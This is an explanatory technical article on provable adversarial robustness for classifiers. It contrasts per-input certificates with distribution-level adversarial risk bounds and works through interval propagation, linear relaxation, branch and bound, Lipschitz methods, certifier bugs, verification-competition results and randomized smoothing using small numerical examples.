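# Adversarial risk bounds and per-input robustness certificates: what each one guarantees

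## Two kinds of robustness guarantee

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right output when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Most work on it concerns classifiers, which assign each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to two independent findings. Battista Biggio and coauthors evaded support vector machines and neural networks by treating the search for a damaging perturbation as a minimization problem. Christian Szegedy and coauthors found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example".

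Networks without special training have almost no resistance to adversarial perturbations. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes one that correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, but 0% once an attacker may shift every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Training on adversarial examples helps considerably. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench gets 93.6% of clean images right and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. But 75.28% is the accuracy against those four attacks, and other perturbations might fool the model on more images. People therefore want guarantees, which are mathematical statements that cover every perturbation up to a stated size,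 tried or not.

"Provable robustness" can refer to two different guarantees. A certificate guarantees that no change within a given distance of a single input, such as a photograph, alters the label the classifier gives it. An adversarial risk bound limits how often an attacker succeeds across a whole distribution of inputs. The two are easy to confuse. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) stress that a certificate is only a local guarantee, and they find that the literature often doesn't specify its global meaning.

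### The definitions, worked on one example

In a one-dimensional example, each input is a single number x. Its class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and given y, x follows a normal distribution with mean 2y and variance 1. The classifier f(x) = sign(x) outputs +1 for x ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. The two classes overlap, so the classifier is wrong with probability Φ(−2), or 2.3%, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

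The attacker may replace x by any point in its perturbation ball:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

Here ε is the radius and ‖·‖ is a norm, which measures the size of a change. On images, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A robustness claim means little without its norm and radius. In one dimension these two norms are equal, and the ball is the interval from x − ε to x + ε. The example uses ε = 0.5.

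Adversarial loss records whether the attacker can win at a labelled input:

loss(x, y) = 1 if some x′ in B(x, ε) has f(x′) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise

*Concave Certificates* (2026) derives this form by taking the worst value of the ordinary zero-one loss over the ball. The ball contains x, so an input that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation has loss 1. In the example, an input of class +1 has loss 1 whenever x < 0.5.

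Adversarial risk is the expected adversarial loss when labelled inputs come from a distribution D:

R(f, ε) = P( some x′ in B(x, ε) has f(x′) ≠ y ), with (x, y) drawn from D

Robust accuracy is one minus the adversarial risk. In the example, the adversarial risk is Φ(0.5 − 2) = Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%, so the robust accuracy is 93.3%. Inputs that the classifier mislabels without an attack account for 2.3 percentage points of the adversarial risk. The other 4.4 points are inputs that it labels correctly until the attacker moves them across 0.

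A certificate at x for radius ε is a proof of the following:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x, ε)

For sign(x) the proof takes one line, since the prediction can't change until x′ crosses 0. The input x = 1.2 therefore has certified radius 1.2, the largest radius for which the method proves the prediction constant. Neural networks have no such simple formula and need much more complex proofs. A sound method never certifies an input that some allowed perturbation would flip, and a complete method also certifies every robust input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines a certificate as sound but not complete, so an uncertified input isn't necessarily vulnerable. For example, a method that proves only half of the true distance to 0 is sound, but at x = 0.8 it proves a radius of 0.4 and can't certify radius 0.5, although no perturbation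 of size 0.5 flips the prediction.

The label y appears nowhere in the definition of a certificate. Take an input of class +1 that happens to fall at −0.8. The classifier answers −1, which is wrong, and the certificate proves that it will go on answering −1 anywhere within 0.8. Brau and colleagues make the same point about networks in general: certifying correctness would require access to the truth at the moment of prediction, and no current method comes close to having that. In the example, 0.6% of inputs are wrong and still receive a certificate at radius 0.5. The full breakdown, with distances measured from the decision boundary at 0, looks like this:

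| Inputs | Share | Prediction | Certificate at 0.5 | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct side, 0.5 or farther from 0 | 93.3% | right | yes | 0 |
| Correct side, nearer than 0.5 | 4.4% | right | no | 1 |
| Wrong side, nearer than 0.5 | 1.7% | wrong | no | 1 |
| Wrong side, 0.5 or farther from 0 | 0.6% | wrong | yes | 1 |

Certified accuracy brings the label back in. On a test set of m labelled inputs, certified test accuracy is the fraction that the classifier gets right and that the method also certifies at radius ε:

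certified test accuracy = (1/m) × (number of i with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and a certificate at xᵢ for radius ε)

Some papers call this verified robust accuracy. Population certified accuracy is the probability that the classifier's prediction is both correct and certified for an input drawn from D. In the example it's 93.3%, while the share of inputs with a certificate, whether or not the prediction is correct, is 93.9%.

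The 0.6-point difference is tiny because sign(x) is a good classifier for this problem, but on harder problems the difference is large. Zargarbashi and colleagues applied randomized smoothing, which certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, to a network for ImageNet, a large photograph collection. At radius 0.14, the method certified 70.06% of the images, but the certified accuracy was only 56.08%, so about one in five certificates guaranteed the stability of a wrong answer. Readers should check which of the two fractions a paper reports.

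### For this input, or on average

The two guarantees look like this side by side:

- Certificate: for this x, for every x′ in B(x, ε), f(x′) = f(x).
- Risk bound: over (x, y) drawn from D, the probability that some x′ in B(x, ε) has f(x′) ≠ y is at most r.

Both cover every perturbation in the ball, so the attacker is equally strong in each. They differ in how they treat x. A certificate holds x fixed and is true whatever distribution x came from. A risk bound averages over x, so it depends on D and is compatible with failure at any particular input. (In the example D is known exactly. In practice it isn't, and a bound computed from data holds only with high probability over the draw of that data.)

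The classifier labels the input x = 0.3 as +1, but a shift of 0.4 moves the input to −0.1 and reverses the label. The adversarial risk of 6.7% is accurate and fairly low, but it doesn't guarantee that the prediction at 0.3 is robust. If the class means moved out to ±4.5, the adversarial risk would fall to Φ(−4), about 3 in 100,000, and inputs like 0.3 would be rarer, but the same shift would still reverse the label there. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, raise this problem for ordinary expected risk, where a model with a low average loss can do arbitrarily badly on any given data point. They regard this as a serious problem where one catastrophic failure is already too many. Ideally they would measure the worst loss over all inputs that can occur. They use adversarial risk as a proxy, although its exact value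 is also intractable to compute. Adversarial risk takes the worst loss near each input but still averages across inputs.

The averaging also assumes that inputs are drawn from D before the attacker perturbs them. An attacker who can choose the starting input as well will start at 0.3, and the 6.7% doesn't apply to that attacker. Only an adversarial risk of exactly 0 would protect every input that D can produce, except for a set of probability zero.

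The proof of the certificate at x = 1.2 uses only the behaviour of f between 0 and 2.4. If the class means were ±0.2 instead of ±2, the two classes would overlap almost entirely, the classifier would err on 42% of clean inputs, and its adversarial risk at ε = 0.5 would be Φ(0.3), or 62%. The certificate at 1.2 would still be valid, with the same radius. One certificate therefore gives no information about the risk, but a collection of them computed on labelled inputs from D does, and certified accuracy is the usual way to extract it.

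The certificate at 1.2 doesn't show that the prediction there is correct. With the original means, an input at 1.2 belongs to class +1 with probability 99.2%, but that probability is calculated from D using Bayes' rule, without the certificate.

### Certified accuracy, robust accuracy and accuracy under attack

Robust accuracy on a test set is the fraction of inputs with adversarial loss 0. For most networks nobody can compute it exactly, since that would mean ruling out every point of every ball. Researchers trap it between two numbers that they can compute:

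certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any particular attack

Certified accuracy is at most robust accuracy, which is at most accuracy under any particular attack confined to the ball, provided all three use the same classifier, test set, norm and radius. If the classifier labels an input correctly and a sound method certifies it, every point in the ball gets the right label, so the input counts towards robust accuracy. An input that counts towards robust accuracy survives every such attack. Counting inputs gives both inequalities. A certificate that holds only with high probability, as in randomized smoothing, can be wrong by chance, so certified accuracy can exceed robust accuracy.

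In the example, both bounds on robust accuracy are loose. The half-distance method from above certifies an input at 0.5 only when x is at least 1 away from 0, which gives a certified accuracy of 84.1%. A weak attack that moves each input by only 0.25 towards the wrong side leaves an accuracy of 96.0%. The true robust accuracy is 93.3%. The gaps come from the certification method and the attack, since the classifier is the same in all three calculations.

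Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bound a network's robust accuracy from below and above, but the bounds can be too far apart to be of much use. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with a loss that rewards provability, for ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 2/255. It gets 79.21% of clean images right and 68.38% under AutoAttack, and its certified accuracy is 65.20%, so its robust accuracy is known to within about three points. Its teacher network, trained only on adversarial examples, does better on clean images (88.67%) and under AutoAttack (72.41%), but its certified accuracy is roughly 0. That figure is extrapolated from the first ten images, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds, and it reflects the verifier's limits. The teacher may well be the more robust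 of the two networks, but the only evidence for that is that attacks failed against it more often.

How strongly a failed attack supports a claim of robustness depends on the attack. When Uesato and colleagues re-examined published defenses with an attack that doesn't rely on the network's gradients, a CIFAR-10 defense with 75% accuracy under its original evaluation fell below 10%, and an ImageNet defense fell from 75% to 0%. The 47% accuracy of adversarial training barely changed. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as the difference between the true adversarial risk and the risk measured by that attack. Obscurity makes the right-hand inequality slack, and nobody can determine it from the attack's results alone.

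Comparing certified accuracy with accuracy under attack can also reveal mistakes. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) compares the two at several radii and finds that accuracy under AutoAttack is higher at each one. If it had been lower at any radius, some certificate would have been false. This result doesn't prove that the certificates are correct, because the attack may be too weak to expose a false one.

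### Which label counts

The adversarial loss above compares f(x′) with y, the label of the clean input. It could instead compare f(x′) with the true label of x′. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the literature by this choice and call the clean-label version corrupted-instance risk and the true-label version error-region risk. They use the term prediction change for the case where f(x′) differs from f(x), which is the event that a certificate rules out. Learning theorists tend to call the clean-label risk "constant in the ball" and the true-label risk "exact in the ball", as in Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) matches the two sets of terms and describes the clean-label version as more widely used.

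The choice matters when a small perturbation can change the true label. Suppose that the true label in the example were sign(x), so that the classifier was right everywhere. The true-label risk would be 0, but the clean-label risk at ε = 0.5 would still be 6.1%, the probability that x lies within 0.5 of the boundary. An attacker can push such an input across the boundary, and the classifier then correctly changes its answer. Gourdeau and colleagues give an extreme case with parity functions, whose label flips whenever one relevant bit flips, so the true function has a clean-label risk of 1 against itself. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) argue in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* that a perturbation that changes the true label shouldn't count as adversarial. They blame the clean-label definition for the apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness. The conflict disappears once they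 count only perturbations that don't change the prediction of a reference classifier, such as human vision, and assume that this reference is optimal.

These objections are fair, and people still use the clean-label version mostly because they can compute it from the label that came with x. The true-label version typically can't be measured, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, because perturbed points don't come with labels. The two losses are identical at any input whose true label is constant over its ball. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) accordingly recommends the clean-label risk where a wide margin separates the classes and the true-label risk where much of the probability lies near the boundary. Image benchmarks seem to have wide margins, as Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that differently labelled images in standard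 datasets lie at least 2ε apart. Adversarial loss and adversarial risk therefore refer to the clean label from here on, which assumes that no perturbation of size ε changes an input's true label.

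## Proving robustness at one input

A perturbation ball contains infinitely many points, so no program can certify an input by testing them one at a time. A deterministic method instead uses the classifier's weights to calculate what the classifier can output anywhere in the ball, without the noise samples that randomized smoothing needs. For a given input x and radius ε, the calculation can end in three ways:

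- Certified: it proves that every point in B(x, ε) gets the same label as x.
- Refuted: it finds a point in B(x, ε) that gets a different label.
- Undecided: it does neither.

Given enough time, a complete method always determines whether an input is robust. The fast methods are sound but incomplete for neural networks, so they leave many robust inputs undecided. Each answer also applies to only one ε. To find the largest radius a method can certify, Brau and colleagues suggest bisection, which repeats the calculation and halves the range of candidate radii each time.

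### The methods, from cheapest to most expensive

The easiest case is a linear classifier, which computes a score w·x + b and picks a class by its sign. The Euclidean distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. For ℓ∞ distance, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights. The prediction is certified for any smaller radius, and for any larger radius a point just past the nearest part of the boundary is a counterexample. Brau and colleagues point out that a linear classifier with small margins has tiny certified radii, so it is certifiable without being robust.

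A neural network has no such formula, but one with two hidden units is small enough to check by hand. Its input is x = (x₁, x₂), and ReLU(t) means the larger of t and 0:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), score = h₁ + h₂ − 1

The class is +1 if the score is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. At x = (1, 0) both hidden units equal 1, so the score is 1 and the class is +1. The attacker may shift each coordinate by up to ε (an ℓ∞ perturbation).

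**Lipschitz** certification divides the score by a bound on how fast it can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r moves the output by at most L·r, so a score of s can't change sign within a distance of |s|/L. With several classes and the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by √2·L, because the difference between two scores can change √2 times as fast as the score vector. Once L is known, this takes one ordinary run of the network. The simplest way to get L is to multiply the constants of the layers. In the example, each layer can double the largest change, so the product is 4 and the certified radius at (1, 0) is 0.25. The smallest valid constant for the whole network is 2, which would give a radius of 0.5.

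Interval bound propagation pushes a lower and an upper limit through the network, one layer at a time:

1. x₁ lies in [1 − ε, 1 + ε] and x₂ lies in [−ε, ε].
2. x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ both lie in [1 − 2ε, 1 + 2ε].
3. For ε up to 0.5, h₁ and h₂ are therefore each at least 1 − 2ε.
4. The score is at least 2(1 − 2ε) − 1 = 1 − 4ε.

The last line stays at or above 0 up to ε = 0.25, so the method certifies that radius. At ε = 0.3 the lower limit is −0.2, so the method leaves the input undecided, although it is robust at that radius. The true radius is 0.5. Up to there, neither ReLU input can go below 0, so the score is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1, which stays at or above 0 until x₁ drops below 0.5. At ε = 0.6 the ball contains (0.4, 0), whose score of −0.2 disproves robustness at that radius. Interval propagation certifies only half the true radius because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs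 x₂ = ε, with the lowest h₂, which needs x₂ = −ε, and no single input has both.

Linear relaxation avoids this loss by bounding the score with linear expressions in the inputs, so that terms can cancel. At (1, 0) x₂ cancels, and the method certifies the full 0.5. It becomes approximate when a ReLU's input t can be either negative or positive. If t lies between l < 0 and u > 0, two straight lines enclose the unit:

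αt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

This matters at the origin, (0, 0), where the score is −1. The class there is −1, so a certificate needs an upper bound on the score that is below 0. Both ReLU inputs t lie in [−2ε, 2ε], and the upper line for each ReLU is t/2 + ε. Adding the two lines gives a score of at most x₁ + 2ε − 1, which is at most 3ε − 1, so linear relaxation certifies every radius below 1/3. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 4ε − 1, so it certifies only radii below 0.25. The true limit on the radius is again 0.5.

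Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the ball according to whether a ReLU is on or off. At the origin with ε = 0.4, linear relaxation gives an upper limit of 0.2, which is undecided. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives two cases:

- If x₁ − x₂ < 0, then h₁ = 0 and the relaxed score is at most 2ε − 1 = −0.2, which settles this part.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the limit is still 0.2, so this part needs another split, on x₁ + x₂. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, the score is x₁ − x₂ − 1. Otherwise it's 2x₁ − 1. Both are at most −0.2.

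The score is negative on all three pieces, so the input is certified. A constraint solver can do the same job. It receives the network as equations, with a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU that may be on or off, and searches the ball for a point with the wrong label. Both approaches are complete, but the number of cases can double with every undetermined ReLU. Brau and colleagues cite the proof by Guy Katz and coauthors that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In practice users set a time limit, and a complete method that reaches the limit also leaves the input undecided.

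| Method | Possible answers | Radius at (1, 0) | Radius at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a linear boundary | certified, refuted | not applicable | not applicable |
| Score divided by the product of layer constants | certified, undecided | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interval bound propagation | certified, undecided | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Linear relaxation | certified, undecided | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Branch and bound, or constraint solving | certified, refuted, undecided at the time limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

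### What the proof depends on

The proof at (1, 0) uses only the network's weights and the input's coordinates, not a distribution, training set or label. It therefore still holds if the network is moved to a new hospital or used with a new camera, but every new input needs its own calculation. For example, at (0.6, 0) the score is 0.2 and the true radius is 0.1, but interval propagation certifies a radius of only 0.05.

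The proof also applies only to those exact weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks that differed only in random seed on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their accuracies were almost the same, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. They ran a leading branch-and-bound tool on the same 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, the tool certified 54.3% of images on average, but the standard deviation across networks was 28.9 points. A network retrained with the same recipe therefore needs new certificates, and the tool may certify far fewer images than before.

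### Speed, network size and control over training

Branch and bound is usually the best choice for certifying an existing network when time allows. Providing a certificate with every prediction requires a much faster method, and fast methods work well only on networks trained for them. Interval propagation takes about as much computation as two runs of the network, so it can be included in each training step, but its bounds on an ordinary deep network are usually too wide to certify anything.

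Lipschitz certification depends on training even more. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network starts with a margin of 10.2 between its top scores and loses all of it within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24. Designers usually get L = 1 by making each weight matrix orthogonal, so that it preserves lengths. A penalty in the training loss makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Designers can guarantee orthogonality by computing the weights with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, or by using an optimizer that keeps them orthogonal. Training must also reward large margins, or the certified radii will be valid but close to zero.

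Leino (2023) shows in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that for any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, some function with the same boundary has exact Lipschitz certificates. Loose certificates therefore come from the particular function that training found, not from the method itself. However, ReLU networks generally can't represent the ideal function, because they are made of flat pieces. Near a corner of the decision boundary, the points at distance ε form a rounded surface, while the region covered by a ReLU network's Lipschitz certificate has flat edges.

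Leino estimates the cost for a corner where d flat boundaries meet at right angles. Opposite the corner is a cube of side ε in which no point gets a certificate. The share of the cube that really lies within ε of the corner is

π^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2 + 1) · 2^d)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. This is 79% in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten, so almost every point in the ten-dimensional cube is robust and uncertified. A larger ReLU network can approximate the rounded surface with more pieces, but then it spends capacity just on being certifiable. The calculation is a thought experiment, and it doesn't show how often real networks have such corners near their inputs.

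The largest certified networks use Lipschitz methods. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, a perturbation of that size changes each value by about 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1, although an attacker may also concentrate it on a few pixels. The networks mix information between image regions by shifting values instead of using attention, the core operation of transformers. Attention multiplies the input by itself, so its rate of change has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

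Branch and bound works on existing networks, but mostly on smaller ones. The best evidence comes from an annual competition that runs every tool on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, nothing for an undecided problem, and −150 for a wrong answer. The main track had 3,373 problems, which included image classification, aircraft collision avoidance and power-grid control. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry that used linear relaxation without splitting produced 544 proofs. That comparison somewhat overstates the value of splitting,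 because the proposers of some problem sets had already removed images that plain linear relaxation could certify.

The share of problems that the winner settled varies a lot with the network:

| Problem set | Network size (parameters) | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 images, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
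| CIFAR-10 images, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| ImageNet images, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG-16 network is by far the largest in the table, but some of its 18 problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, yet more than a third of their problems remained unsolved at a radius of just 1/255.

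Networks trained to be certifiable can also be hard to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organizers, contributed six such networks and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images undecided. A wider version was more accurate on clean images (85.37% against 83.54%), but its certified accuracy was 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. Its robust accuracy could be from 60.28% to 74.61%, so the lower certified accuracy doesn't show that the wider network is less robust.

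### When the certifier itself is wrong

The program that computes the numbers in the proofs above can have bugs. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways to make a published Lipschitz certifier by Klas Leino and coauthors certify inputs that aren't robust.

Small weights can make a certifier report robustness that a network doesn't have. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in the last. The changes cancel out, so the network is no more robust than before. But the certifier's code added a small constant, 10⁻⁹, to avoid dividing by zero, and with small weights this made the computed Lipschitz constant far too low. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The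 researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

The other two flaws are simpler. When all of a network's scores were equal, the certifier approved the prediction at every radius, even though such an input lies on the decision boundary. An attacker who has the weights can search for these inputs. When weights were close to the smallest positive value the number format can hold, the Lipschitz constant rounded to 0, so the certifier again approved every radius.

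Fixing these bugs wouldn't have been enough, because power iteration, the algorithm that estimates each layer's constant, is unsound. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by the layer's matrix and the matrix's transpose, and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has a true constant of 2. Power iteration from (1, 1) gives successive estimates of 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997, all too low, and from (0, 1) it gives 1 at every step. Since the certified radius is the margin divided by L, an estimate that is too low gives a radius that is too large.

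Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the constant from above. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes further roots to undo the repeated squaring. For the same matrix, the successive estimates are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. Stopping early gives a smaller certificate, but it is still valid.

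They also wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification. The specification requires that if the program certifies an output at a given radius, the network is robust at that radius around every input that produces the output. The program uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers and tracks the error whenever it shortens a fraction. On an MNIST network, it certified 95.74% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, against 95.76% for the unverified code, so the stronger guarantee barely reduced coverage here. It did require more computing time and limit network size. Finding the constants took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, but each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds. The CIFAR-10 network was only 57.7% accurate, and the certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms.

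Even there, a gap remains because the specification describes a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, which trains in reduced precision, so the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Rounding was also an issue for the competition's organizers, who in 2026 stopped accepting counterexamples slightly outside the allowed ball because loosening the ball could make a correct proof look wrong.

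In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN, also gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Many of these were false refutations. Agate had 955 such answers, and its developer traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. Anyone can easily catch a false refutation by running the network on the proposed point, but a false certificate comes to light only if somebody finds a counterexample.

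The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, against 123 for the overall winner. Nobody produced a counterexample, so the rules counted all 200 as correct, and a false proof among them would have gone unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problem sets, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that any of these proofs is false. To test for such errors, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and the winner's only wrong answer came from that set. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require tools to output their proofs so that a separate, much simpler program can check them.

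## Randomized smoothing at one input

Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input. It doesn't use the network's weights, so it works for any architecture, including transformers, which the deterministic methods handle poorly. But the certificate holds only with high probability, and it applies to the majority-vote classifier rather than the original network.

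The original network is the base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f picks most often on copies of x with Gaussian noise:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise η adds an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ to every value of the input. Mathias Lecuyer and coauthors used such a classifier for the first certified defense on ImageNet, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work relies on. Suppose that on the noisy copies f returns class A with probability pA, and every other class with probability at most pB, where pB is no larger than pA. Then g returns A at every point whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

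R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ from the first example. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because a standard normal variable falls below 2.33 with probability 99%. The theorem assumes nothing about f, and it still holds if pA is only a lower bound on A's probability. The other classes have total probability at most 1 − pA, so pB can always be set to 1 − pA. The radius then simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is positive when pA is above one half.

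We can check the formula on the classifier sign(x). At x = 1.2 with σ = 0.5, a noisy copy stays above 0 with probability Φ(1.2/0.5) = Φ(2.4), or 99.2%. The formula gives a radius of 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2, which is the true distance to the boundary.

### Why the formula holds

The proof is easiest with two classes. An attacker moves x by δ, a vector of length r. We know only that f returns A on a share pA of the noisy copies of x. Among all classifiers consistent with this, the proof finds the one whose share of votes for A drops the most after the move.

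1. The noisy copies of x and of x + δ form two Gaussian clouds of equal width, with centres r apart. At any point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original one is exp((2δ·(z − x) − r²) / (2σ²)). This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ.
2. The worst f returns A on the points that the move makes rarest, which are those farthest back against δ. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing.) Its A region is therefore a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
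3. Along the direction of δ the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ. For the half-space to hold a share pA of the copies of x, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) beyond x.
4. The move brings the centre of the cloud r closer to the boundary, so A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).
5. That share is above one half exactly when r < σΦ⁻¹(pA).

Any other f with the same pA gives A at least this share of the votes, so g still returns A. With pA = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the worst-case boundary is 1.16 from x. A perturbation of length 1 leaves A with at least 62.8% of the votes.

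With more than two classes, the worst case for a competitor B is that its region is the half-space on the far side, in the direction of the move, where the move increases B's share the most. A move of length r therefore raises B's share to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). At r = R, this upper bound equals the lower bound on the top class's share.

Cohen and colleagues also point to a later, more general result, that Φ⁻¹ of A's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Smoothing is thus a kind of Lipschitz certification whose constant, 1/σ, is known in advance for any f.

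### Turning votes into a radius

For a neural network nobody can compute pA exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with an algorithm they call CERTIFY:

1. Run f on n₀ = 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label as the guess for A.
2. Run f on n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on pA that is valid with probability at least 1 − α, where α = 0.001. The Clopper–Pearson bound does this. It is the smallest probability at which a count this high would still have more than a 0.1% chance.
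4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The fresh copies matter because a label may win the first count partly by luck, and reusing those votes would then overestimate its probability. If the first step picks a label other than g's answer, the algorithm will almost always abstain, because that label's true probability is at most one half.

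Suppose σ = 0.5 and the classifier labels 99,000 of the 100,000 copies as A. The observed share is 0.99, and the lower bound on pA is about 0.989. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so the certified radius is about 1.14. If pA were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 1.16, so sampling uncertainty reduces the radius by about 0.02.

The failure probability α is over the random noise drawn for this one input, and its meaning for a set of certified inputs must be worked out separately.

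### The ceiling on the radius

The lower bound can't reach 1, even if every vote agrees. With n unanimous votes it equals α^(1/n), because a class with exactly that probability would still win all n votes with probability α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. So at σ = 0.5, no input can get a radius above 1.91.

For sign(x), an input at x = 3 is truly robust up to distance 3. Practically every noisy copy votes +1, and the certificate still stops at 1.91. More copies help very little:

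| Noisy copies n | Radius if all votes agree | Radius if 99% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 1.11 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 | 1.16 |

(Both columns use σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.)

This ceiling explains why published curves of certified accuracy against radius fall gradually and then drop to zero at one point. On ImageNet, the σ = 0.5 classifier of Cohen and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 29% at radius 1.5 and 0% at radius 2.0. Their σ = 1 classifier, whose ceiling is 3.81, still has 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.12, certified accuracy is 60% at radius 0.25 and zero at 0.5, just past the ceiling of 0.46. These zeros come from the limited number of votes, and the classifier may be robust on many inputs at those radii.

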